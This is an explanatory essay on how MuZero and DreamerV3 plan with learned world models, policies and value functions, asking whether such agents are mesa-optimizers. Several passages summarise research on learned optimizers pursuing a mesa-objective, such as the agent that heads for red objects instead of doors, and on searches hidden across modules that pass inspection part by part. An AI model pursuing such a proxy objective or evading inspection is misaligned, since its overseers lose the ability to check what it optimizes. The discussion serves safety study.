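# Planning by jointly trained world-model, policy and value modules: are MuZero and Dreamer-style agents mesa-optimizers?

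## What do a world model, a policy and a value function do, and what is a mesa-optimizer?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some agents learn only a rule for acting. Others also learn to predict what their actions will lead to and to score the situations they reach. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a well-known agent of this second kind, which reached superhuman play in three board games without being given their rules. The Dreamer family of agents has similar parts but uses them differently. A module is a separately defined learned part of such an agent. The combined system is the modules together with the fixed code that connects them and picks the action.

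AI safety researchers ask whether systems like MuZero and Dreamer are mesa-optimizers, meaning learned systems that run an optimization process of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. Whether it applies depends on what happens inside a system, not on how well the system performs, so this section begins with the modules.

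### A robot at a fork

At every time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to the next state. Rewards often come late, and an agent that maximized only the next one would do badly on most tasks. The goal is therefore to maximize the return, the sum of all future rewards. Designers usually discount the return by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

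G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A delivery robot is at a fork between two corridors. The left corridor has a parcel worth 2 points just inside it and is a dead end after that. The right corridor yields nothing for two steps, then leads to a loading bay worth 10 on the third. With a discount of γ = 0.9, going left returns 2 and going right returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 0.4, going right returns only 1.6, so going left is better. The discount is therefore part of the task, and the designers set it.

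A **policy** is a function from a situation to probabilities over actions, usually written π(a|s). After training, the robot's policy might give "right" a probability of 0.95 at the fork. These probabilities are enough to choose an action now, but they contain no information about the loading bay or anything else down the corridor. If a janitor blocks the right corridor with crates, out of sight of the fork, the policy will still give "right" a probability of 0.95 until further training changes it.

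A **value function** estimates the total future reward from a situation:

v(s) = E[G | the agent starts in s and follows π]

The condition about π is easy to overlook. For a robot that always turns right, the fork is worth 8.1. For one that tosses a coin there, it is worth 5.05, the average of 2 and 8.1, although nothing about the building has changed. And a value function of this type cannot choose a corridor by itself. It scores the place where the robot stands, and it has no information about which place a left turn leads to. (Some agents learn a score for every action in every state, written Q(s, a), and can act by taking the highest one. MuZero's value function scores states only.)

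The **world model** takes a state and an action and predicts what follows, usually the next state and the reward. In many modern agents this state is a latent state, an internal vector of numbers that need not resemble anything in the robot's surroundings. The model can predict what happens if the robot turns right, whether or not that is a good plan, but it does not choose the action. If it also predicts rewards, a programmer could in principle run it through every sequence of actions, add up the rewards and pick the sequence with the highest total. This quickly becomes impractical, because twenty two-way choices in a row already give 1,048,576 sequences, and many tasks never end.

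The modules do much better together. The world model predicts one step down each corridor, and the value function scores the place where that step ends. The left turn earns 2 and leads to a dead end worth 0, so its score is 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2. The right turn earns nothing and leads to a spot worth 9, because the 10 points are two steps away from there, so its score is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The world model doesn't need to predict past the first step because the value function estimates the rewards that come later. In a bigger building, the policy would also help by narrowing down which turns are worth trying.

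The calculation also needs a step that works out both scores, compares them and picks the larger. None of the three modules contains this step, so either a programmer writes it or training has to produce it.

### Planning now and planning beforehand

Here, planning means searching over possible futures, which a model generates and some procedure compares. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, more generally treat any planning method as a procedure that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model. That policy may still fail in the real environment if the model is wrong, as when a robot plans a route straight into crates that its model leaves out.

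A designer can use this procedure at two times. Decision-time planning happens when the agent acts. The agent runs its model forward from its current state, picks an action, usually discards the intermediate scores, and starts again at the next state. The calculation at the fork was a very small example. Background planning happens during training. The agent practises on experience simulated by the model to improve a stored policy or value function across many states, not just its current one. When it later acts, it only has to consult what it has stored. Our robot could train on thousands of imagined trips overnight and turn right in the morning without comparing any options.

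Once the crates are in the world model, a robot that plans at decision time will turn left the next time it compares its options, while a robot that relies on background planning needs more simulated practice before its policy shifts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this quick adaptation as a key advantage of decision-time planning, provided that the model is accurate, and lists MuZero as a notable example. Decision-time planning requires computation at every step, which is a bigger problem for a robot that has to catch something than for a chess program.

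Neither style is always better. In Alver and Precup's analysis, background planning does better in the classical versions of the two methods, which store the values and the model in simple tables. In modern versions, decision-time planning could match or beat it, both while the agent was still learning its model and when the task changed. These experiments are illustrative and don't establish a general ranking. The boundary between the styles is also partly a convention. Alver and Precup count as decision-time planning any algorithm that does some planning when choosing an action, whatever else it does during training.

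In reinforcement learning, the usual definition of decision-time planning requires an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a broader characterization that drops this requirement. By that characterization, a network with no part labelled "world model" might still plan if training had led it to predict and compare futures internally. The labels on an agent's modules would then not reliably show where planning happens.

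### Optimizers, and optimizers that training finds

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Planning algorithms qualify. So do the learning algorithms that train neural networks, since they search through possible parameter settings for ones that do well on the training objective.

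Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the human designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would do the job. Similarly, according to the paper, training lowers an ordinary image classifier's error rate, but the classifier does not generally search for anything when it labels a picture.

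Two robots can behave identically at the fork even though only one of them is searching. The first has a trained policy that outputs "right". The second computes 2 for left and 8.1 for right, and picks the direction with the larger number.

When one optimizer produces another, there are two objectives to keep apart. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process that selects the learned system the base optimizer; in practice it is usually some form of gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in many small steps. Its criterion is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the system that training finds is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (the authors chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion by which it chooses between its own possible outputs is the mesa-objective. With B for the base objective, M for the mesa-objective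 and θ for the parameters, and on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its objective, the arrangement is:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))]

π(θ) = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)]

The upper line is training, and the lower line is what the trained system does when it runs. B appears only in the upper line. Training selects policies by how well they score, so any M that yields good behaviour on the training tasks will pass. The paper gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Pursuing "reach a door" and pursuing "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects instead of the doors.

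Why would training produce a searching system at all, when it could simply install good habits? The paper offers a toy model, in which the same work can be done in either of two places. Let P be the total optimization effort available in training, N the number of different situations the agent must handle, each needing its own policy, and x the effort the learned system itself spends on each situation as it arises. Building a system able to spend x costs training f(x), and the rest of the training effort has to stretch over all N situations. Each situation then receives

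(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 50x. With 10 situations, a system that does no search gives each one 100 units, while a system with x = 10 gives each one 60, so the system without search does better. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 15, and the system that searches does better. Search becomes more useful as the environment becomes more varied. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and the model does not address whether gradient descent could find such a system. It does explain why the paper expected mesa-optimization to arise in diverse environments, and why board games, which constantly produce new positions, were already hard to play by habit alone.

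### The puzzle of the joined modules

MuZero fits awkwardly into this scheme. Training produces the modules that predict rewards, values and promising actions, but programmers wrote the Monte Carlo tree search that combines them. The search builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time, favouring promising branches. Nobody designed any single module to plan, yet the combined system clearly compares futures before it moves.

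It is unclear whether the definition should be applied to each module or to the whole agent. Taken singly, the modules look like the policy, value function and world model of the robot at the fork, none of which had to compare anything. Together with the search, they look like the robot that computed both scores, except that the search did not come from training. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this arrangement in the best Go, chess and shogi programs of the time, and describe combining a hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics as a case of people "explicitly making an optimizer". They also suggest that such built-in search might reduce the pressure on the learned part to develop a search of its own. They use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that implements an optimization process, and warn that it does not mean a subsystem or a little agent hidden inside a network. This settles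 the case of a single network but leaves it unclear what to say about several modules combined with ordinary code. A sharper definition isn't available to settle the matter, since they say that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

This question matters because so much depends on finding optimizers. According to the paper, an advanced system might run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, or run an intended one toward the wrong objective. One safeguard is to inspect the learned system and check whether it is optimizing, and for what. Engineers usually inspect a system part by part, because they can isolate and test the parts. But if optimization can be spread over several parts, each part may pass inspection. An inspector who examined the robot's policy, value function and world model separately would find a table of habits, a table of scores and a predictor,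 and could approve all three without finding the search that decides where the robot goes.

The search in MuZero is unlikely to be overlooked, because anyone with access to the source code can read it. The scoring is harder to inspect, because the search ranks futures by rewards and values that trained networks predict, and the code reveals rather little about which futures the search favours. Where the connections between modules are also partly learned, even the search might not be written in the code.

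## How does MuZero choose a move from three learned functions?

MuZero succeeded AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while the conventional chess program Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero needed fewer because a trained network directed its search toward promising moves. Its programmers supplied the rules of each game, which, as Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, the search used in three places: to compute the position after each move in the tree, to exclude illegal moves, and to stop a line of play when the game was over. MuZero replaces all three uses with a learned model. Its search still receives the list of legal moves in the actual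 position, but further down the tree no rule blocks an illegal one. The search rarely considers illegal moves there, because they never occur in the games the policy trains on and the policy soon stops predicting them. The search can also continue past checkmate, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same value from then on.

### The functions h, g and f

Three learned functions do the predicting:

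s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the agent's past and current observations into a latent state, s⁰. In Go, its input covers the last eight board positions. In chess, it covers the last 100, because the network could not otherwise predict some draws. In Atari games, it consists of the last 32 screen images and the accompanying actions. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a hypothetical action, and outputs the predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a policy p and a value v. The superscripts count imagined actions, so s³ is the latent state after three of them.

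The world model consists of h and g, while the policy and the value function are two outputs of the single network f, so the three functions do not match the three modules one to one.

Once h has run, the search needs no further observations and works entirely in latent states, which for Atari are 6 by 6 grids with 256 numbers in each cell. Schrittwieser and colleagues required these numbers to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies, but not to contain enough information to redraw the screen. The original g is deterministic, so each action in a given state has exactly one successor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later variants, including Stochastic MuZero, which handles environments where chance affects the outcome.

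Trying every sequence of actions is impractical in Go, where the 362 possible actions on a full-sized board give about 131,000 sequences of just two moves. In board games, MuZero runs 800 simulations per move, which take about a tenth of a second on DeepMind's hardware. In Atari, where there are at most 18 actions, it runs 50. MuZero therefore has to be very selective about which futures it examines, and it uses Monte Carlo tree search to select them.

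### One simulation

Each node of the search tree is a latent state, and each branch is an action. For every action a at every node s, the program stores a visit count N(s, a), an average return Q(s, a) and a prior P(s, a), which is the probability the policy gave the action when the node was added to the tree. It also stores the reward and next state that g predicted, to avoid computing them twice. The search calculates Q from the predicted rewards and values in the tree, since no network in MuZero outputs it.

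A simulation starts at the root, the agent's current situation, and has three stages.

The first is selection. At each node the program follows the action with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a)) · (c₁ + log((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂))

ΣN is the total number of visits to all actions at that node. This is MuZero's version of the PUCT rule (for "predictor" and "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). The Q term favours actions that have done well so far. The rest is a bonus that is larger for actions with a high prior and few visits. An action's bonus shrinks when the search visits it and grows when the search visits other actions, so the search eventually returns to any action with a prior above zero. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. With c₂ this large, the logarithm has little effect. After 800 visits, it has raised the factor in the last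 bracket only from 1.25 to about 1.29.

When selection reaches an action that has no node yet, the program expands the tree. It calls g once to get the reward and the new latent state, and f once to get that state's policy and value. It then adds the state to the tree with all its counts at zero. Older Go programs estimated the chance of winning at this point by playing random moves to the end of the game, which was the "Monte Carlo" part of the search (Julian Schrittwieser, *MuZero Intuition*, 2020). MuZero uses the value network's estimate instead.

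The last stage is the backup. For each action on the path, the program adds up the rewards from that action onward and the value at the new node, with the usual discounting:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

where r₁ is the reward for the action itself and n is the number of steps from there to the new node. It then updates the action's average and count:

Q ← (N · Q + G) / (N + 1)

N ← N + 1

After the last simulation, the visit counts at the root become the search policy. An action with 400 of 800 visits gets a probability of 0.5, and the agent either samples from these probabilities or takes the most visited action. Counts are a safer basis for the choice than average values, because an average can rest on a single optimistic prediction, while an action collects many visits only if its score stays high as its bonus shrinks.

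### Six simulations at a fork

Suppose the delivery robot is at a new fork and its networks predict the following. The policy gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4. Neither turn earns a reward by itself. The value function gives the spot after a left turn 0.3 and the spot after a right turn 0.25. Beyond the left turn, all rewards are 0 and all further values are 0.1. Beyond the right turn there is a second fork, where the policy gives left a probability of 0.8. Turning left there earns a reward of 1, turning right earns 0, and all later rewards and values are 0.

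The policy therefore favours left, and the value function also rates left higher, at 0.3 to 0.25. A robot that looked only one step ahead would go left too.

The example leaves out discounting and the logarithm to keep the arithmetic short, so the score is Q + 1.25 · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N). Untried actions have a Q of 0, and if scores tie, the search picks the action with the higher prior.

In simulation 1, neither move has been visited, so both scores are 0 and the search picks left because it has the higher prior. The new node has a value of 0.3, which becomes the average for left.

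In simulation 2, left scores 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.675 and right scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.5. The search goes left again and one step further, where the reward is 0 and the value is 0.1. The average for left falls to (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

In simulation 3, left scores 0.2 + 0.75 × √2/3 = 0.554 and right scores 0.5 × √2 = 0.707. The search now picks right, whose score comes entirely from its bonus. The new node has a value of 0.25.

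In simulation 4, left scores 0.2 + 0.75 × √3/3 = 0.633 and right scores 0.25 + 0.5 × √3/2 = 0.683, so the search goes right. At the second fork, no move has been visited yet, and the search goes left because that move has a prior of 0.8. g predicts a reward of 1 for it, which raises the average for right at the first fork to (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625.

In simulation 5, left scores 0.2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.7 and right scores 0.625 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.958, so the search goes right. At the second fork, left scores 1 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 1/2 = 1.5 and right scores 1.25 × 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.25, so the search goes left. This move earns the reward of 1 again and leads to a new node with a value of 0, which brings the average for right at the first fork to 2.25/3 = 0.75.

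In simulation 6, left scores 0.2 + 0.75 × √5/3 = 0.759 and right scores 0.75 + 0.5 × √5/4 = 1.030. At the second fork, left scores 1.471 and right scores 0.354. The return is again 1, so the average for right at the first fork ends at 3.25/4 = 0.8125.

| Simulation | Score, left | Score, right | Path | Return | Left afterwards (visits, Q) | Right afterwards (visits, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
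| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.3 | 1, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.5 | left, then one step on | 0.1 | 2, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.707 | right | 0.25 | 2, 0.2 | 1, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.683 | right, left | 1 | 2, 0.2 | 2, 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.958 | right, left, one step on | 1 | 2, 0.2 | 3, 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.759 | 1.030 | right, left, one step on | 1 | 2, 0.2 | 4, 0.8125 |

Left has 2 visits and right has 4, so the robot turns right, even though the policy and the value function both favored left at the first fork. The world model would have predicted the reward if given the pair of turns that leads to it, but it does not rank moves. The preference for right first appears in the visit counts, which the hand-written search produces.

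The policy still had a large influence because it guided which futures the search examined. Suppose we keep the world model and value function the same but swap the priors at the second fork, so that the policy gives left only 0.2 there. Simulation 4 then turns right twice and finds no reward. The average for right drops to 0.125, simulations 5 and 6 both go left, and the count ends at 4 to 2 in favour of left. A longer search would correct the mistake, but by the same rules it would not find the reward until simulation 17.

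### What the full version adds

The biggest omission from the example is normalization. The PUCT rule adds Q to a bonus computed from probabilities, which only makes sense if both are on a similar scale. In Atari they are not: the highest total score is 21 in Pong and over a million in Atlantis, as Schrittwieser notes in a comment below *MuZero Intuition*. MuZero therefore rescales every Q by the lowest and highest values in the tree so far:

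Q̄ = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

This normalization would have changed the example quite a bit. Before simulation 3, the highest Q in the tree is the 0.2 for left and the lowest is the 0 of the untried actions, so normalization stretches 0.2 to 1. Left then scores 1.354 and right scores 0.707, so simulation 3 goes left. The search would first go right in simulation 8 and find the reward in simulation 9, and right would overtake left in visits after 15 simulations. That is well within the budget of 50 simulations used for Atari, but a real MuZero with only six simulations would have gone left at this fork.

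Atari also has a discount of 0.997 per step, while board games have no discount and give a reward of −1, 0 or +1 only at the end. In two-player games, the search has to account for the opponent's replies. With enough simulations, its value estimates approach the values under best play by both sides, if the model is accurate.

During training, the agent also needs to try moves it does not currently favour. In board games, the program adds random noise to the priors at the root. In Atari, it samples every action from the visit counts, after raising each count to the power 1/T and rescaling. The programmers set the "temperature" T to 1 at first, 0.5 from halfway through training and 0.25 for the last quarter. With the same counts of 2 and 4, the robot would choose right with probability 0.67, 0.80 and 0.94 at these three settings.

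### What do the visit counts maximize?

The PUCT rule looks like a recipe that somebody tuned until it worked, and to a large extent it was. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it nevertheless comes close to solving a definite optimization problem. Write π for the policy prior at a node, q(a) for the search's average return for action a, and y for any candidate set of probabilities over the actions. The visit shares approximate

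π̄ = argmax over y of [ Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(π, y) ]

The sum is the expected value of acting according to y. KL(π, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/y(a)), which is 0 when y equals the prior π and grows as y moves away from it. The search approximately maximizes expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the policy prior. The penalty would be infinite if y gave zero probability to an action with a positive prior, so π̄ gives every such action a positive probability.

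The weight of the penalty depends on the number of simulations N and the number of actions |A|. With the logarithm left out and c as the constant from the PUCT rule, it is

λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

For the robot after six simulations, λ is 1.25 × √6/8 = 0.38. With the final averages of 0.2 and 0.8125, the probability of choosing right is 0.72 in the exact solution, compared with 0.67 from the visit counts. If the averages stayed the same, the exact probability would rise to 0.85 after 50 simulations (λ = 0.17) and 0.96 after 800 (λ = 0.044). As the search gets longer, the result depends less on the policy's original probabilities and more on the values the search has found.

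The proof shows that, if we treat visit counts as continuous, the action with the highest PUCT score is the one whose next visit would increase the objective fastest. That action's share of visits also never exceeds its share in π̄. (Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for every action here to avoid dividing by zero.) Because each simulation adds a visit to such an action, the visit shares follow π̄ as it changes.

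It is harder to say how closely the visit shares follow π̄. If the averages q did not change during the search, no visit share could differ from its target by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). This bound is 1/8 for two actions and six simulations, but about 0.31 for Go's 362 actions and 800 simulations, which is too loose to be very informative. In a real search, the averages also keep changing. When the search finds a very good branch late, π̄ shifts at once, but the visit counts need many more simulations to catch up.

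Grill and colleagues tested whether this lag matters by replacing the visit counts in a scaled-down MuZero with an exactly computed π̄. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, the exact version did much better than the visit-count version with 5 simulations per step, but the two scored about the same from about 24 simulations. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from training the policy on π̄. In two simulated running tasks, the exact version scored 644 against the visit-count version's 533 in one and 882 against 887 in the other, though each figure comes from only three training runs.

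The result also connects MuZero to methods that do not search. Regularized policy optimization is a standard way to train a policy, in which each update raises the expected value while a penalty discourages moving too far from the old policy. MuZero's search does something very similar for the single situation the agent faces when it acts. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) combined this kind of update with a learned model and matched MuZero's Atari scores with an agent that acts directly from its policy network, without deep search.

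Nobody wrote this objective into the program, which matters for whether MuZero is an optimizer. The programmers wrote the PUCT rule, and Grill and colleagues later worked out what it approximately maximizes. The objective's averages q come from the rewards and values that g and f predict, its prior comes from f, and its weight λ comes from the code. So with any finite number of simulations, the policy network's prior is part of what the search maximizes, in addition to saving search time.

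### Gumbel MuZero and guaranteed improvement

MuZero trains its policy to imitate the search, so the search should produce a better policy than the one it started from. The PUCT rule does not ensure this when there are fewer simulations than actions. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Following the policy earns 0.2 on average. A planner that spends its only two simulations on the two most probable actions never considers the third, so it earns 0 even though its values are perfectly accurate.

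Their alternative, Gumbel MuZero, chooses at random which actions to examine, in a way that keeps the policy's probabilities intact. The program draws a random number g(a) for each action from the Gumbel distribution (no relation to the dynamics function g) and adds it to the action's logit, the unnormalized log-probability that the policy network outputs. The action with the highest total is then an exact random sample from the policy. The n highest totals give n different actions, sampled without replacement. The search evaluates these n actions and picks the one with the highest

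g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function. If the values q are correct, the expected value of the chosen action A is at least that of following the policy:

E[q(A)] ≥ Σ π(a) · q(a)

To prove this, let B be the action with the highest g + logit. B is always among the n actions under consideration, and it is the action the agent would have taken by sampling from its policy. The search then adds σ(q) to every total. If a different action A overtakes B, then σ(q(A)) must be larger than σ(q(B)), since A was not ahead before, so q(A) is larger than q(B). The search therefore either keeps the policy's own choice or replaces it with a better one. The argument needs the same random numbers in both steps, because with fresh ones B might no longer have the highest g + logit.

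In the three-action example, two draws without replacement include the valuable third action about 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the planner picks that action whenever it is drawn and earns about 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 for the policy and 0 for the planner that selected actions by highest probability.

When it has enough simulations, Gumbel MuZero distributes them by sequential halving. Given 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, it runs four rounds of 50 simulations each, divides each round equally among the remaining actions, drops the worse half after every round, and plays the last one left. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of these methods, notes that the original algorithms instead sample the move from the visit counts. Gumbel MuZero also no longer trains the policy on visit counts, which contain little information after two or three simulations.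 Danihelka and colleagues calculate the training target from the values the search found, and use the policy's average value for unvisited actions. They also describe a full version, which applies the same idea at the deeper nodes. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) describes Gumbel search as policy improvement repeated inside the tree to improve the policy at its root.

In Go on a 9 by 9 board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. On the full-sized board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded ordinary MuZero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a provable improvement of this kind is unusual among variants of Monte Carlo tree search, which people often use mainly as heuristics.

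The guarantee depends on correct action values. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on the method for robot-like tasks, lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions. In MuZero the values come from g and f, which are learned and sometimes wrong, so in practice the improvement is not certain. Danihelka and colleagues found some evidence of this in Beam Rider, an Atari game whose screen does not show everything that matters. The agent scored worse when they scaled up σ so much that the values far outweighed the policy's logits.

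## How do Dreamer-style agents plan with the same parts?

MuZero runs its search at every move. Dreamer agents also have a world model, a policy and a value function, and in both systems programmers wrote the code that compares possible futures. In Dreamer agents, that code runs only during training.

Dreamer's design grew out of PlaNet, which learned a latent world model from images and used it to plan by search at decision time (Burchi and Timofte, 2024, *MuDreamer*). Dreamer kept this type of world model and added a policy and a value function that learn from simulated experience. So the type of world model does not determine when an agent plans.

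The best-known Dreamer agent is DreamerV3. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) applied it to more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control and Minecraft, with one set of settings. In April 2025, *Nature* published a version of the paper with the same central results, titled *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). In papers on Dreamer, the actor is the policy network and the critic is the value network.

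### A world model with a memory

DreamerV3's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Its latent state has two parts. The vector h is a memory that the model updates at every step, and z is a random sample that represents what the memory alone could not predict. With x for the observation, a for the action and "~" for "sampled from", the model consists of six learned functions:

Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

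Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

Reward predictor: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Continuation predictor: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The encoder and the dynamics predictor both produce a distribution over z, but the encoder receives the current observation, while the dynamics predictor uses only the memory. Training brings the two distributions closer by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The dynamics predictor can then replace the encoder when there is no observation, so the model can predict futures that the agent has never seen.

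Suppose a janitor blocks the delivery robot's right corridor with crates one day in five, at random. A well-trained dynamics predictor would give the crates a probability of 0.2, so about a fifth of the imagined trips would encounter them. The original MuZero has to represent both possibilities in a single next state, because its dynamics function is deterministic.

The continuation flag c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, so that the agent does not count rewards after the end. The decoder, which MuZero lacks, reconstructs the observation from the latent state in order to make the latent state informative. In one demonstration, DreamerV3's world model received five images of a maze and a list of actions, and predicted the next 45 images. The actor does not use these images.

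### Practising on imagined trajectories

For each training update, the program draws 16 recorded sequences of 64 steps, and the encoder turns them into latent states. Starting from one of these states, the actor picks an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The actor then picks another action in the predicted state, and the process repeats up to a fixed horizon, which Hafner and colleagues give as 16 in their main text and 15 in their list of settings. The two figures agree if the 16 includes the starting state. MuDreamer, which follows the same procedure, also imagines 15 steps.

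These trajectories do not branch, because the actor samples one action at each imagined state and the program never goes back to try another, whereas MuZero's tree search does. Variety comes from running many trajectories. If one starts from every state in the batch, as Burchi and Timofte describe, a single update covers 1,024 trajectories and 15,360 imagined steps. At the Atari settings, that is about 480 imagined steps for each action the agent takes in the real game. MuZero's search adds at most 50 imagined steps per action in Atari, but all of them explore what could follow from the current position.

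Fifteen steps is a tiny part of a Minecraft episode, which can last 36,000 steps. The discount factor is γ = 0.997, so a reward 15 steps away counts for 96% of its value. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, about 96% of the discounted return would come after the imagined trajectory ends, and the critic has to estimate that part.

DreamerV3 combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates in a λ-return. In Burchi and Timofte's notation, it is

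Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ · cₜ₊₁ · [(1 − λ) · vₜ₊₁ + λ · Rₜ₊₁]

and at the last imagined state R is simply the critic's value v. (The DreamerV3 paper prints r, c and v with the index t. Writing t + 1 makes it clear that the value belongs to the state the action leads to.) The program works backwards from the end of the trajectory. At λ = 0, the formula would use one imagined reward and then rely on the critic. At λ = 1, it would add up all the imagined rewards and use the critic only at the end. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95, which gives about half of the weight to the estimate that uses all 15 rewards and spreads the rest over shorter ones.

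The robot's original fork, where the right corridor leads to a loading bay worth 10 on the third step, shows what this does. The discount there was 0.9. Early in training, the critic might rate the first spot in the right corridor at 4 and the second at 6, when their correct values are 9 and 10. Suppose an imagined trip goes right all the way and the episode ends at the bay. Working backwards:

From the second spot: R = 10

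From the first spot: R = 0.9 × (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 10) = 8.82

From the fork: R = 0.9 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 8.82) = 7.72

The true return is 8.1, while the critic alone would estimate 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. One imagined trip to the bay therefore corrects most of the error. If imagination stopped after two steps, just short of the bay, the result at the fork would be only 4.80. But other imagined trips start further down the corridor, and the critic learns from them that the second spot is worth 10. After that, even the two-step trip gives about 7.9 at the fork. In this way, information about distant rewards spreads back to states from which no single imagined trajectory is long enough to reach them.

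The critic learns to predict these returns. DreamerV3 also trains it, with a smaller weight, on the rewards in the recorded sequences. The critic outputs a probability distribution over returns, and the program uses the mean as v.

The actor learns from the difference between the return of an imagined trajectory and the critic's prediction for the state where it started:

Aₜ = (Rₜ − v(sₜ)) / max(1, S)

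where S is a running measure of how widely returns vary, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The update changes the actor's parameters in the direction that increases

Σ [Aₜ · log π(aₜ | sₜ) + η · H(π(· | sₜ))]

while treating the A values as fixed. H is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. Its small weight, η = 0.0003, keeps the actor exploring. Dividing by S lets the same η work for games with very different scores.

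If the critic rates the fork at 3.5 and S is 6, the trip to the loading bay has A = (7.72 − 3.5)/6 = 0.70. An imagined trip to the left, which returns 2, has A = −0.25. The update makes "right" more probable and "left" less probable. The program compares each trip's return with the critic's estimate rather than comparing the two trips directly, and the actor's preference for the better corridor builds up over many updates.

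This fits Alver and Precup's broad description of planning, though each update is only a small step toward a better policy.

### When the trained agent acts

A trained DreamerV3 agent does much less. At each step, the sequence model updates the memory with the previous state and action, the encoder adds the new observation, and the actor outputs probabilities. The agent samples an action from them, in Hafner and colleagues' words "without lookahead planning". It generates no alternative futures and has no step that would compare them. (Whether a trained network could do something similar internally is a separate question.)

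The agent therefore still runs its world model, but only the parts that keep track of the present. It does not need the dynamics predictor, the reward predictor or the critic to choose an action. If an engineer changed the trained reward predictor to give the loading bay a reward of −10 instead of 10, a MuZero robot could turn left at the next fork, while the Dreamer robot would keep turning right until more imagined practice had changed its actor.

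DreamerV3 achieves high scores even though it acts without search. Hafner and colleagues report that it outperformed MuZero on a set of 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation. The results vary widely by game. DreamerV3 scored 41,888 to MuZero's 17,087 in Frostbite, but 24,079 to MuZero's 51,310 in Ms. Pacman. The comparison does not isolate the effect of search, because the agents also differ in their networks, training losses and settings.

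In Minecraft, the task was to find a diamond, which requires first collecting materials and making a series of tools. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, without human examples, while none of the three algorithms that Hafner and colleagues ran for comparison found any. By the end of training, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

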